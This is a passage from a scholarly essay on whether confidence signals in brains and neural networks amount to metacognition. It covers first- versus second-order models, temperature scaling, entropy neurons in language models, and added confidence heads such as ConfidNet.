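### More than two options

First-order confidence can fall as low as 1/n when there are n options, so its floor is 0.5 only for two-way choices. A classifier choosing among five diagnoses might give them probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. It would output the first diagnosis with 30% confidence, which implies that the diagnosis is probably wrong, even though the classifier has not evaluated anything a second time.

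A first-order system cannot rate another answer above the one it chose. Fleming and Daw define error detection as the chosen action having a lower subjective probability than an alternative, which is equivalent to confidence below 0.5 only when there are two options. Open questions have many possible answers, so an answer with a 20% probability can still be the one a language model rates highest. A model's statement that it is "only 20% sure" is therefore not evidence of second-order evaluation, and claims to have found such evaluation in language models need other evidence.

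The definition also assumes that the system chooses its top answer, but language models often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A model can therefore give the diagnosis it assigned 25% and afterwards rate the 30% one higher, using only its original probabilities. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the second judgment with those probabilities, not just with the answer the model gave.

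### Evidence from brains

The best-known evidence for a shared signal comes from Kiani and Shadlen (2009), *Representation of confidence associated with a decision by neurons*. Monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction of motion by looking at one of two targets. On some trials, they could instead choose a third target for a smaller but certain reward. Kiani and Shadlen recorded from the lateral intraparietal area, where neurons linked to a target fire faster as evidence for that target builds up. The monkeys tended to take the certain reward when this activity was of intermediate strength (Fleming, 2024, *Metacognition and Confidence*). The activity predicted whether they would take it even among trials with the same stimulus, so one quantity seemed to account for both choice and confidence.

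Fleming adds that the monkeys could have solved the task by estimating either their uncertainty about the dots or their own chance of being right, and that neither the behavior nor the recordings distinguish the two. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* describes a later experiment that interfered with the evidence itself, using light to suppress neurons in a visual area that processes motion. This temporarily biased both the monkeys' choices and their confidence. A first-order system would behave this way, but so would a second-order system whose two signals both depend on that area, so the result is weaker evidence for the first-order account than it first appears.

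In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded populations of neurons in the same parietal area. Shortly before the monkeys reported their choice, the neurons associated with the target carried information about whether the choice was correct. They show that this information would produce the patterns of confidence that people display. But as with a linear probe, finding the information does not establish that the animal uses it.

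The usual example of judging a decision is Kepecs's rats, which waited longer for a reward after a correct choice than after an error. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (2008), Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues varied how hard the odors were to tell apart. Some orbitofrontal neurons showed the X-pattern, in which confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors as the task gets easier. Fleming and Daw's simulations produce this pattern in all three models, so it doesn't show that the rats noticed strong evidence against a wrong choice. In the first-order model, an easy odor rarely pushes the signal to the wrong side of the border, and when it does, the signal usually lands close to the border, where confidence is low.

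| Prediction | First-order | Post-decisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence below 0.5 in a two-way choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Making the choice changes confidence | No | No | Yes |

*Confidence and metacognition* (Miyoshi, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Lak and colleagues used a drug to inactivate the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. The rats' confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy, but their ability to tell odors apart did not change. In people, researchers used electrodes on the brain's surface to decode a choice between faces and houses about 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared, mostly from the back of the brain. They could decode confidence only at around 450 milliseconds, and from more regions, including frontal and parietal ones.

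These findings show that confidence depends on some machinery of its own, but not that this machinery has its own evidence. Damage to a device that merely reads the decision signal would also spoil confidence and spare the decision. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial network that learned to represent its decision and its confidence with a single variable. According to Miyoshi and colleagues, a network of this kind still reproduced cases in which people's confidence does not track their accuracy. For example, people are more confident about a stronger image even when added noise keeps the task just as hard.

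People's ability to catch their own errors is harder to explain with one signal. When someone presses the wrong key in a speeded task, an electrical signal called the error-related negativity peaks at the scalp about 100 milliseconds later, before any feedback. Fleming and Daw think detection this fast fits better with a separate stream of evidence that runs in parallel with the decision, though new evidence arriving after the choice could in principle cause the signal, as in the post-decisional model.

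Only the second-order model predicts that making a choice affects confidence, because only in that model does the choice provide information that the confidence signal lacks. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Some rated their confidence after deciding, and others rated it after seeing the word but before deciding. Those who decided first were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Fleming and Daw had predicted before learning of the data. The predicted drop in overall confidence was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports a similar improvement in two experiments and a drop in confidence in one of them.

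People who rate their confidence after choosing also have more time to think, which could explain some of the improvement. Extra time would not as easily explain the results of a study in which Fleming and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. Pulses that favored the response a person did not make lowered their confidence in correct choices without changing how often they were right. So the second-order account has reasonable support in people, at least for some tasks. Fleming and Daw do not claim that all confidence works this way, and much of the animal evidence is compatible with the simpler account.

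### Meta-d′ and the ratio of 1

The worked example also shows why a high AUROC says little about independence. Psychologists measure performance on a two-way task by d′, the distance between the centers of the two bell curves in units of their standard deviation. They calculate it from the rate at which an observer chooses +1 in each state:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.841) − Φ⁻¹(0.159) = 1 − (−1) = 2

A first-order observer with d′ = 2 is right 84% of the time, and her confidence has an AUROC of 0.80. If a harder task lowers her d′ to 1, she is right 69% of the time and her AUROC is 0.66. She reads her own signal perfectly in both cases, so the drop in AUROC is due entirely to the task.

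Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to correct for this. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal first-order observer would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence on right and wrong answers. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, meta-d′/d′. A person with a d′ of 2 whose confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66 has a meta-d′ of about 1 and an efficiency of about 0.5.

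An observer who reads off the strength of her decision without loss has a ratio of 1, even though she does no second evaluation. A low ratio is also possible with a second evaluation. The observer who suspected an error has two uncorrelated signals of equal noise, which give her an AUROC of 0.92 and a ratio well above 1. If her confidence signal were 3.4 times as noisy, her AUROC would drop to 0.66 and her ratio to about 0.5, although her evaluation would be just as independent.

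Maniscalco and Lau suspected that ratios above 1 were artifacts, for example of estimation error. Fleming and Daw reply that such ratios routinely appear in human data and are to be expected if the confidence signal has extra information. But a first-order system can also produce a ratio above 1 when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of the questions in a two-choice test are trivial and half are pure guesswork. The system gets 75% right, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.35 and an ideal AUROC of 0.71. If it has high confidence on the trivial questions and low confidence on the others, its AUROC is 0.83.

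This is a serious problem for language models, since researchers usually test them on questions that vary enormously in difficulty. The ratio may also depend on the subject of the questions. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Cacioli computed it for four models on trivia questions from four domains and found large differences between domains within each model, which a single figure per model would hide.

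The underlying theory also fits language models badly in other ways. An open question doesn't have two possible states with a bell curve for each, so a researcher must decide what d′ means before calculating it. Kiani and Shadlen could show a monkey the same dots repeatedly and find different neural activity each time, but a network without a random element computes the same logits whenever it receives the same question. The variation then comes from differences between questions, which the theory was not designed to describe. Fleming notes that even in human research, critics have questioned whether the ratio is fully independent of a person's accuracy and general tendency toward high confidence. Miyoshi and colleagues still consider it a reasonable stopgap because no existing measure has all the properties researchers want.

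One alternative avoids the bell curves and measures how much a confidence score reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) applies a measure of this type, meta-I2r, to language models. Models with higher meta-I2r gained more accuracy when they answered only the half of the questions on which they were most confident, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The measure is therefore useful to anyone deciding which answers to keep, but it does not show whether a confidence score came from a second evaluation, because a first-order signal can also be highly informative about which answers are right.

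## Does rescaling a network's outputs tell it anything about itself?

Some confidence modules rescale a trained network's outputs with a formula fitted to held-out examples. Of all confidence modules, these are the most likely to be only adjusting the score of the primary decision.

### Three formulas and how engineers fit them

John Platt's method, from 1999, suits a classifier that produces a single logit z for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mole is malignant. Without rescaling, the probability of "yes" is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Platt scaling replaces it with

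q = σ(az + b)

The constant a stretches or shrinks the logits, and b shifts them all toward one answer, which can change the decision. With a = 1 and b = −1, the predicted probability that a mole with a logit of 0.5 is malignant falls from 62% to 38%, and a system that picks the more likely class now outputs "benign".

Isotonic regression finds the step function that best fits the held-out outcomes without ever giving a higher score a lower result. It assumes no particular formula. Suppose four moles have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the moles with 0.7 and 0.9 are malignant. Counting malignant as 1 and benign as 0, the outcomes are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Because the outcome drops from the second mole to the third, the method averages those two and assigns 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so two moles that had different scores now have the same one.

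Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017, has no shift and works for any number of classes. It divides every logit by one positive constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

| Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The first class has the highest probability at both temperatures, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling has this property. More flexible linear methods, which can mix the logits of different classes, will change some of the network's answers.

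To fit the temperature, an engineer runs the finished network on the held-out examples and picks the T that minimizes the average negative log-probability of the right labels. Training minimized the same quantity, but changing T can still lower it on the held-out examples. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can lower this quantity further only by becoming more confident. The network makes more mistakes on the held-out examples, and high confidence in a wrong answer raises the average sharply. Suppose a classifier gives its answer a probability of 92% on each of 100 held-out moles but gets only 73 right. The best T is then about 2.45, which turns 92% into 73%, and the engineer uses that T for every later patient.

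Guo and colleagues tried several methods on image and text classifiers. These are some of their ECE figures:

| Data and network | Before | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes), ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 4.99% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes), ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 4.77% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (articles on 20 topics), deep averaging network | 8.02% | 5.52% | 4.11% |
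| Reuters (articles on 8 topics), deep averaging network | 0.85% | 1.15% | 0.91% |

They also tried giving each class its own constant, but the fitted constants came out nearly equal, so a single constant was enough to correct most of the miscalibration. Temperature scaling still works on networks with standard training. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it lowers the ECE of a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into ten classes from 4.16% to 1.14%. When the same kind of network had been trained with a method meant to improve calibration, its ECE was already 0.60%, and temperature scaling raised it to 0.70%.

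### What happens to the order of the answers

With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how answers rank by confidence. Confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)), where g is the gap between the logits, so a larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature. The AUROC therefore stays the same. Suppose a clinic sends a mole to a doctor whenever the classifier's confidence is below 80%. Rescaling with a temperature of 2.5 sends more moles to the doctor, but the clinic could get the same list by keeping the original scores and raising its threshold to 97%.

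With three or more classes, the order can change.

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10 | 0.731 | 0.53 |
| 3, 1.3, 1.3 | 0.732 | 0.41 |

The second answer has slightly higher confidence than the first at a temperature of 1, but much lower confidence at 5. The first answer has only one serious rival, since a logit of −10 still adds little after division by 5. The second has two rivals, and both gain probability as the temperature rises. The new order is better only if answers with several moderate rivals are wrong more often than answers with one strong rival. In practice the effect seems to be small. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) found differences in discrimination close to zero, none of them statistically significant.

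So a rescaled score does about as well as the original score on the test of accuracy. The three-class example slightly complicates the test of independence, because two answers with almost the same top probability end up with quite different confidence. The rescaled score therefore contains information that the top probability leaves out, but that information comes from the other logits, which took part in the same decision. If a researcher holds all the logits constant, the rescaled score cannot vary. Like any first-order signal in Fleming and Daw's sense, it also cannot rank another answer above the chosen one.

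### Whose fact is the temperature?

A defender of temperature scaling could reply that the fitted temperature is a piece of self-knowledge, because a value of 2.45 means that this network's logits are, on average, about two and a half times too large. Mattei and Loureiro's analysis supports the claim about the logits. They show that at the best temperature, the average negative log-probability of the correct held-out labels equals the average expected under the rescaled probabilities. The temperature therefore measures how far the original outputs were from this match.

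However, anyone who has the network's outputs and the right answers can learn this fact. They don't need the logits, since the published probabilities give the same result. According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox used the same constant in 1958 to check probability forecasts, and medical researchers still use versions of his test. Cox could have applied it to a weather forecaster without knowing how she makes her forecasts. The rescaled score depends on the network's processing because the logits do, but the rescaling itself adds no privileged access.

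The constant can also be a very poor guide to the network's accuracy. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the fitting procedure pushes the temperature toward zero, and the confidence of every later answer toward 100%. That is reasonable if the classifier is perfect, but Mattei and Loureiro think the held-out set is more likely to be too small. They suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above.

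The constant sits in the engineer's code and not in the network, but this is a weak reason to dismiss the reply. The engineer could divide the weights and biases of the last layer by 2.45 and delete the extra line of code. The network would then contain the constant and produce exactly the same probabilities as before. If the system did not know about its overconfidence before the change, it is hard to see how moving a division could give it that knowledge.

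A better objection is that the temperature is the same for every answer. Shea's definition of metacognition is inclusive, but it still requires one subsystem to evaluate another in a context-sensitive way, and a fixed temperature doesn't respond to the input. The thermostat with the jitter circuit does better because its circuit responds to how noisy the thermometer is at the time. Some researchers have used a second network to choose a different temperature for each input. That could meet Shea's requirement, but the second network would then be doing the evaluating.

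A defender could compare the temperature to general beliefs people have about themselves that do not vary from case to case, such as "I am usually too confident", which Perner and Carruthers would presumably count as metacognitive. One difference is that a person can use this belief to check her work more carefully, or drop it after a run of good forecasts, while the temperature only divides logits. Another is that the number means nothing by itself. Users of language models often set a temperature by hand to make the text more or less varied, and a value chosen for this purpose encodes nothing about overconfidence. The defender can answer that a fitted value gets its meaning from the way the engineer fitted it, which is a respectable view of how representations get their content. Even then, the value would represent an average over past examples, not an assessment of the present answer.

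### When the data change

The fitted temperature works only to the extent that later examples resemble the held-out ones. Guo and colleagues assumed that both come from the same distribution. Suppose the clinic buys a cheaper camera that takes blurrier pictures, and the classifier is now right on only 60% of the moles to which it gives a raw probability of 92%. The correct temperature would be about 6, but the system still divides the logits by 2.45 and outputs 73%. Its confidence falls only if the blurrier pictures produce smaller gaps between the logits.

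Ovadia and colleagues tested this on a large scale in 2019. As *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarizes their results, rescaling fell short when the data changed, while ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained networks, stayed better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found the same problem in newer networks. Rescaling clearly helped on ordinary and mildly corrupted images, but its benefit shrank sharply as the corruption got worse. Under severe corruption, the rescaled scores could be worse calibrated than the originals.

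*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, in a network that classifies satellite images, a temperature fitted on clear images left ECE almost unchanged under moderate cloud, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before scaling. A different output layer, whose uncertainty depends on the input, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. Inputs can also change without becoming harder to read. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration of Zero-Shot LLM Fake-News Detectors* (2026) examines attacks that rewrite a news story in another style while its correct label stays the same.

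An engineer who knows what has changed in the data can sometimes correct for it. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, distinguishes two cases. If only the mix of inputs has changed, she can give more weight to the held-out examples that resemble the new ones, provided there are any. If the proportions of the classes have changed, as in a clinic with more melanoma patients, she needs a different correction. Both corrections require information about the new data that the temperature does not contain. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) makes a similar point about networks that process graphs, where even methods that learn a separate temperature for each node fail when the new data differ from the data used to fit them.

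### A temperature control inside language models

Some language models contain neurons that do something like temperature scaling, by an amount that varies from token to token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these "entropy neurons" operate. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In the example with logits of 3, 1 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the entropy from 0.52 to 0.91.

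Each layer of these models adds its output, number by number, to a running list of activations, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Before the model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the list's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives every list the same overall size. A matrix then turns the 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, one for each token. Because of how this matrix is weighted, changes to the list along about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write mostly in these directions, with unusually large weights.

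They affect the output because LayerNorm divides by the size of the whole list, including the part the matrix ignores. Suppose the part the matrix uses has length 1 and would yield logits of 3, 1 and 0. If a neuron adds a component of length √3 in an ignored direction, the total length becomes √(1 + 3) = 2. LayerNorm then divides by twice as much, so the logits fall to 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The top probability drops from 0.84 to 0.63, as it would with a temperature of 2.

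To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in the model's prediction error. They then repeated the test with LayerNorm's divisor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect was about the same in both tests. For six entropy neurons, it was much smaller with the divisor frozen, so most of their influence passes through LayerNorm. That share was about 80% in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

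One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge. It makes the model's predictions slightly worse when the model is right, but prevents very large penalties when the model is confidently wrong. In one test, the model read 100-token passages twice in a row, which made the second copy easy to predict. Holding the neuron at its average level from the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition returned the neuron's activity almost to its level on the first copy. So the neuron seems to respond to an internal signal that the text is repeating, and lowers the model's confidence in response.

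In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the mechanism by replacing LayerNorm's varying divisor with a constant, then briefly retrained GPT-2 to compensate. Entropy neurons should then have no effect, and in GPT-2 Medium, holding the three strongest ones constant no longer made a difference. The model also became overconfident, as its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 and its ECE rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first ECE figure as 0.0019, but gives its interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues consider the increase too large for these neurons alone to explain.

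Entropy neurons also do not seem to explain why models become more confident after the later training that turns them into assistants. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar output weights, before and after this training. But it compared the neurons' weights, not their activity, so the later training could still have changed when they switch on. The neurons may also have other functions. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that they suppress copying from the prompt when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, and that disabling them significantly changes the text the model generates.

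These neurons do better on the test of use than a fitted temperature, since experiments show that they change the model's output. They can also change how answers rank by confidence, even with two options, because their effect varies from case to case. It is unclear whether the new ranking separates right answers from wrong ones any better, since Stolfo and colleagues measured prediction error and entropy rather than AUROC.

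These neurons do less well on independence, because their effect is already part of the probability the model outputs. They help produce the first-order signal rather than a separate assessment of it. Kumaran and colleagues likewise describe this research as concerning the calibration of outputs, not how a model computes a representation of its confidence while it answers.

Self-specificity is doubtful here for the same reason Perner doubted it in the monkeys. Repetition is a property of the text, so an outsider could detect it by reading the prompt. Training may only have made the neuron lower the model's confidence when text repeats, much as a monkey may have learned only that some trials are difficult. To show that the neuron monitors the model's own processing, a researcher would have to find that its activity predicts errors even when passages are equally repetitive and the model was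 equally confident about them before the neuron acted. Even that would not show that the model represents the signal as information about itself.

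## Do added confidence networks monitor the network they are attached to?

Unlike a fitted temperature, which is the same for every input, an added network receives information about each answer, so it can rate two answers differently even when they have the same softmax probability. Psychologists built some early networks of this kind to model how people know that they know something.

### Knowledge in a system and knowledge for it

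In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given "Maria" and "wife", for example, it had to output "Roberto". Its inputs never mentioned nationality, but some internal units came to respond to it. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, argue that the network still knew nothing about nationality, because it could use this information only to name relatives. They borrow Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith's distinction between knowledge in the system and knowledge for the system, and argue that the network had only the first. They think a second network could begin to change this by taking the first network's internal states as input and using them for something else.

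In one experiment, a network learned to recognize the ten digits of a digital watch, and a second network read the first one's 100 hidden units and placed a high or low wager on each answer. The second network was trained to wager high on right answers and low on wrong ones. It mostly wagered low early in training, when most answers were wrong, and high later, when most were right. After about 40 passes through the digits, when half of the answers were right, its wagers were no better than chance. So for much of its training, the second network seems to have followed the first network's average success, which doesn't require assessing individual answers. Its wagers improved after that point, but so would those of a network that always wagered high, because the first network was getting more answers right.

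### Comparing inputs with outputs

In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) designed a second-order network that depends less on any one task. They wanted to reproduce experiments by Persaud and colleagues, in which people made a decision and then bet on whether it was right.

The first-order network in their main design is an autoassociator, a network that learns to reproduce its input as its output. Its most active output unit gives its answer, such as the location of a stimulus. A comparator layer with fixed connections then calculates the difference between each input unit and the matching output unit. Two wagering units each compute a weighted sum of these differences, and the more active unit determines whether the wager is high or low. Only this last step requires training on right and wrong answers.

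Suppose a clean input pattern of 1, 0, 0 and a noisy one of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 both produce the output 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, which is the same answer at the same strength. Subtracting the output from the input gives 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 for the clean pattern and 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 for the noisy one, so the network can wager high on the first and low on the second. This design can therefore pass the test of independence in principle. Pasquali and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast it with models in which confidence depends on the strength of the signal that produced the decision.

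They first used it to simulate blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex can locate or identify things that they report not seeing. Persaud and colleagues had tested the patient GY, who located faint stimuli fairly well but usually bet low on his answers. In the simulation, 15 networks learned to locate patterns and wager on their answers at the same time. The researchers then tested them on the same patterns and on noisier versions, which represented stimuli below the threshold of awareness. The networks were right 80.0% of the time above the threshold and 78.5% below it. But their wagers were advantageous (high on a right answer or low on a wrong one) in 66% of trials above the threshold and only 48.5% below it.

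Pasquali and colleagues conclude that the networks wagered at chance below the threshold, but this seems inconsistent with their own figures. The AUROC column below is calculated from the other figures, which are percentages of all trials.

| | Right, high wager | Right, low wager | Wrong, high wager | Wrong, low wager | Advantageous | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, below threshold | 29 | 49.5 | 2 | 19.5 | 48.5 | 0.64 |
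| Networks, above threshold | 50.5 | 29.5 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 66 | 0.70 |
| GY, below threshold | 12 | 62 | 6 | 20 | 32 | 0.47 |
| GY, above threshold | 72 | 18 | 2 | 8 | 80 | 0.80 |

Below the threshold, 94% of the networks' high wagers were on right answers, compared with 72% of their low wagers. The wagers separated right answers from wrong ones, but the networks wagered low too often to benefit. GY's wagers on faint stimuli carried almost no information about whether he was right, so the simulation does not reproduce the most striking feature of his behavior. The share of advantageous wagers is also a poor measure of monitoring, because a network that always wagered high would have scored 78.5% below the threshold and 80% above it.

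The next simulation tested whether wagering could carry over to a new task. In the human experiment, people memorized strings of letters such as "TSXVPP" without being told that an artificial grammar had produced them. They could then tell new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones better than chance, but bet well only after the researchers explained the rules. Pasquali and colleagues first trained the wagering units on random patterns. The first-order network learned only half of these patterns, and the wagering units learned to wager high when its output matched its input. The researchers then reset the first-order network and trained it on the grammar, leaving the wagering units unchanged. After short training, the network was right on 72% of strings, and 56% of wagers were advantageous. After long training, these figures were 98% and 65%. A network in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop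 on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same contrast, with 3 passes through the training strings for the implicit condition and 12 for the explicit one.

The wagering units had learned the general rule that a poor match between input and output tends to mean an error. Pre-training makes it unlikely that they had only memorized which letter strings were hard.

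A third simulation used a gambling task in which players choose from four decks of cards and bet on whether the next card will win. The second network reads the first network's hidden units without a comparator, and both networks learn during the task. When the second network learned slowly, its wagers lagged behind improvements in the choice of deck, as people's bets do. When it learned quickly, the lag almost disappeared. Pasquali and colleagues think that the knowledge in this case remains knowledge in the system, not knowledge for the system, because the second network is tied to one task and does not represent the accuracy of the first network's knowledge as such.

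They may be right about generality, but the evidence on self-specificity counts against their view. The comparator receives only the first-order network's inputs and outputs, so anyone who recorded both could do the same subtraction. The wagering units also kept working after the researchers reset the first-order network, which suggests that they had learned a way to check any autoassociator rather than facts about a particular one. The gambling network, however, does receive information from inside the network it evaluates.

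Both papers are part of a larger argument about consciousness. Higher-order thought theories hold that a state is conscious only if the system has higher-order knowledge of it. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* summarizes this as the view that consciousness means knowing that one knows. Cleeremans and colleagues also require that the system care about what happens to it, so for them a second-order network would be at most a step toward consciousness. Pasquali and colleagues deny that any of their networks are conscious, and they think a simple second-order representation is itself unconscious unless a further representation is about it. If so, a system could assess its own answers without being conscious of anything. Comstock would not call this metacognition, but none of the five tests requires consciousness.

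### Confidence heads for image classifiers

Engineers later attached confidence heads to much larger networks, usually to catch errors rather than to explain the mind. ConfidNet, the head that Corbière and colleagues built in 2019, learns to predict the probability that a frozen classifier gives to the true class. They chose this target because it is a good indicator of whether the classifier is right. If the probability is above 1/2, the classifier must be right, because no other class can have a higher one. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the classifier must be wrong, because some other class must have a higher one.

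The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so the head has to estimate this probability from activations. Training minimizes the squared error, and the best estimate by that measure is the average

c = Σₖ pₖ × P(true class = k | activations)

where pₖ is the classifier's probability for class k. Suppose that the classifier's probabilities are already correct given the activations. The formula then becomes Σₖ pₖ², and a mole with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08 gets a confidence of 0.85. That is only another rescaling. The head can add information only if the classifier's probabilities are wrong in ways that the activations reveal.

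ConfidNet's results suggest that it adds a little. Its AUROC was 0.921 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 0.915 for the classifier's top probability. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.863 and 0.857. Its advantage was larger on a measure that focuses on finding errors, where it scored 49.9% on CIFAR-10 and the top probability scored 45.4%. However, Corbière and colleagues did not control for the other class probabilities, so part of the gain may come from information already in the classifier's output. A follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), found that a deeper head did not perform better.

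The confidence branch that DeVries and Taylor (2018) introduced in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* has a more unusual kind of training. They compare it to an exam in which a student can ask for hints but loses some marks for each one. The classifier has two branches that read the same activations. One outputs the class probabilities, and the other outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the procedure replaces each class probability pₖ with

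pₖ′ = c × pₖ + (1 − c) × yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Low confidence therefore buys a hint, by moving the probabilities toward the correct answer. The cost appears in the quantity that training minimizes:

L = −log p′(true class) − λ log c

The constant λ sets the price of hints. If p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, the cheapest choice is

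c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p))

or 1 if this is greater than 1. With λ = 0.5 and p = 0.2, for example, the best c is 0.42, and L falls from 1.61 without a hint to 0.84 with one. If p is above 2/3, a hint costs more than it saves, and the best c is 1. The best confidence thus depends on the same quantity that ConfidNet predicts, the probability of the true class, although DeVries and Taylor never use it as a target.

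DeVries and Taylor had to address several problems in training the branch. It tended to drift toward full confidence on every image, so they adjusted λ during training to keep the total penalty for hints near a fixed level. The classifier could also rely on hints instead of learning difficult distinctions, so they offered hints on only half of the images. And when the classifier got every training image right, the branch began to give low confidence to easy ones, because it had no errors to learn from. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a small held-out set instead of the training images, its score for finding errors on handwritten digits fell from 57% to 33% with one classifier, because the classifier made too few mistakes on the held-out set.

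The network receives hints only during training. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the finished system takes its class from the ordinary branch and uses c only as a score. The finished network therefore cannot ask for a hint and change its answer, as a student can.

In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained one network to classify images and, at the same time, to predict whether its classifications were right. A shared encoder turned each image into a list of activations, which fed two output layers, one for each task. The target for the confidence output was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusted the whole network for both outputs, so the confidence target could influence how the network represented images.

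The network did not learn a separate evaluation, although such a direct target would have allowed it to. In the version that distinguished two digits, two dimensions accounted for over 97% of the variation in the encoder's final activations. One dimension predicted the decision. The other predicted confidence and was close to the absolute value of the first (R² = 0.86). For images with values of −2 and +2 on the first dimension, the network would choose different digits with about the same confidence. This is nearly what Fleming and Daw's first-order model does, even though the network has a separate confidence output.

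| Network | What the confidence part reads | What it learns to predict | Does confidence change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator network | Differences between inputs and outputs | Whether the answer is right | No |
| Gambling network | Hidden units of the first network | Whether the chosen card wins | No |
| ConfidNet | The classifier's activations, and later those of a retrained copy | The probability of the true class | No |
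| Confidence branch | The same activations as the class branch | When a hint is worth its price | Only during training |
| Webb and colleagues' network | The final activations of a shared encoder | Whether the answer is right | Only through shared training |

None of these heads meets the requirement that the system use its confidence score while running, unless one counts an outside rule that acts on the score. Webb and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded for correct answers and had a third option, declining to answer, which earned a smaller but certain reward, much like the opt-out key given to monkeys. Because declining was one of the network's own actions, a signal of uncertainty did affect what this version did.

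### Hard images, or images that are hard for this network?

A confidence head may simply be a second classifier that sorts images into easy and hard, while the first network sorts them into melanoma and benign. Its output would then be about the images and not the first network, just as a textbook chapter on difficult diagnoses isn't about any particular doctor. Perner raised the same objection to the monkey experiments.

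Several results support the view that added confidence networks learn which inputs tend to lead to errors. When DeVries and Taylor trained their confidence branch on points from two classes in a plane, confidence was low where the classes overlapped and any classifier would make mistakes. In experiments by Webb and colleagues, confidence depended on which image features had predicted errors during training. Like people, their network was more confident about higher-contrast images even when added noise made them no easier to classify. This confidence gap was 0.05 when both contrast and noise varied in training and 0.27 when only contrast varied, and it reversed when only noise varied.

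The cause of this bias in people is disputed. Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, show that an ideal observer also gives extra weight to evidence for its choice if it considers many alternatives. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* questions whether such a bias is needed to explain human confidence. The effect of changing the training images is good evidence about this network, whatever the explanation in people.

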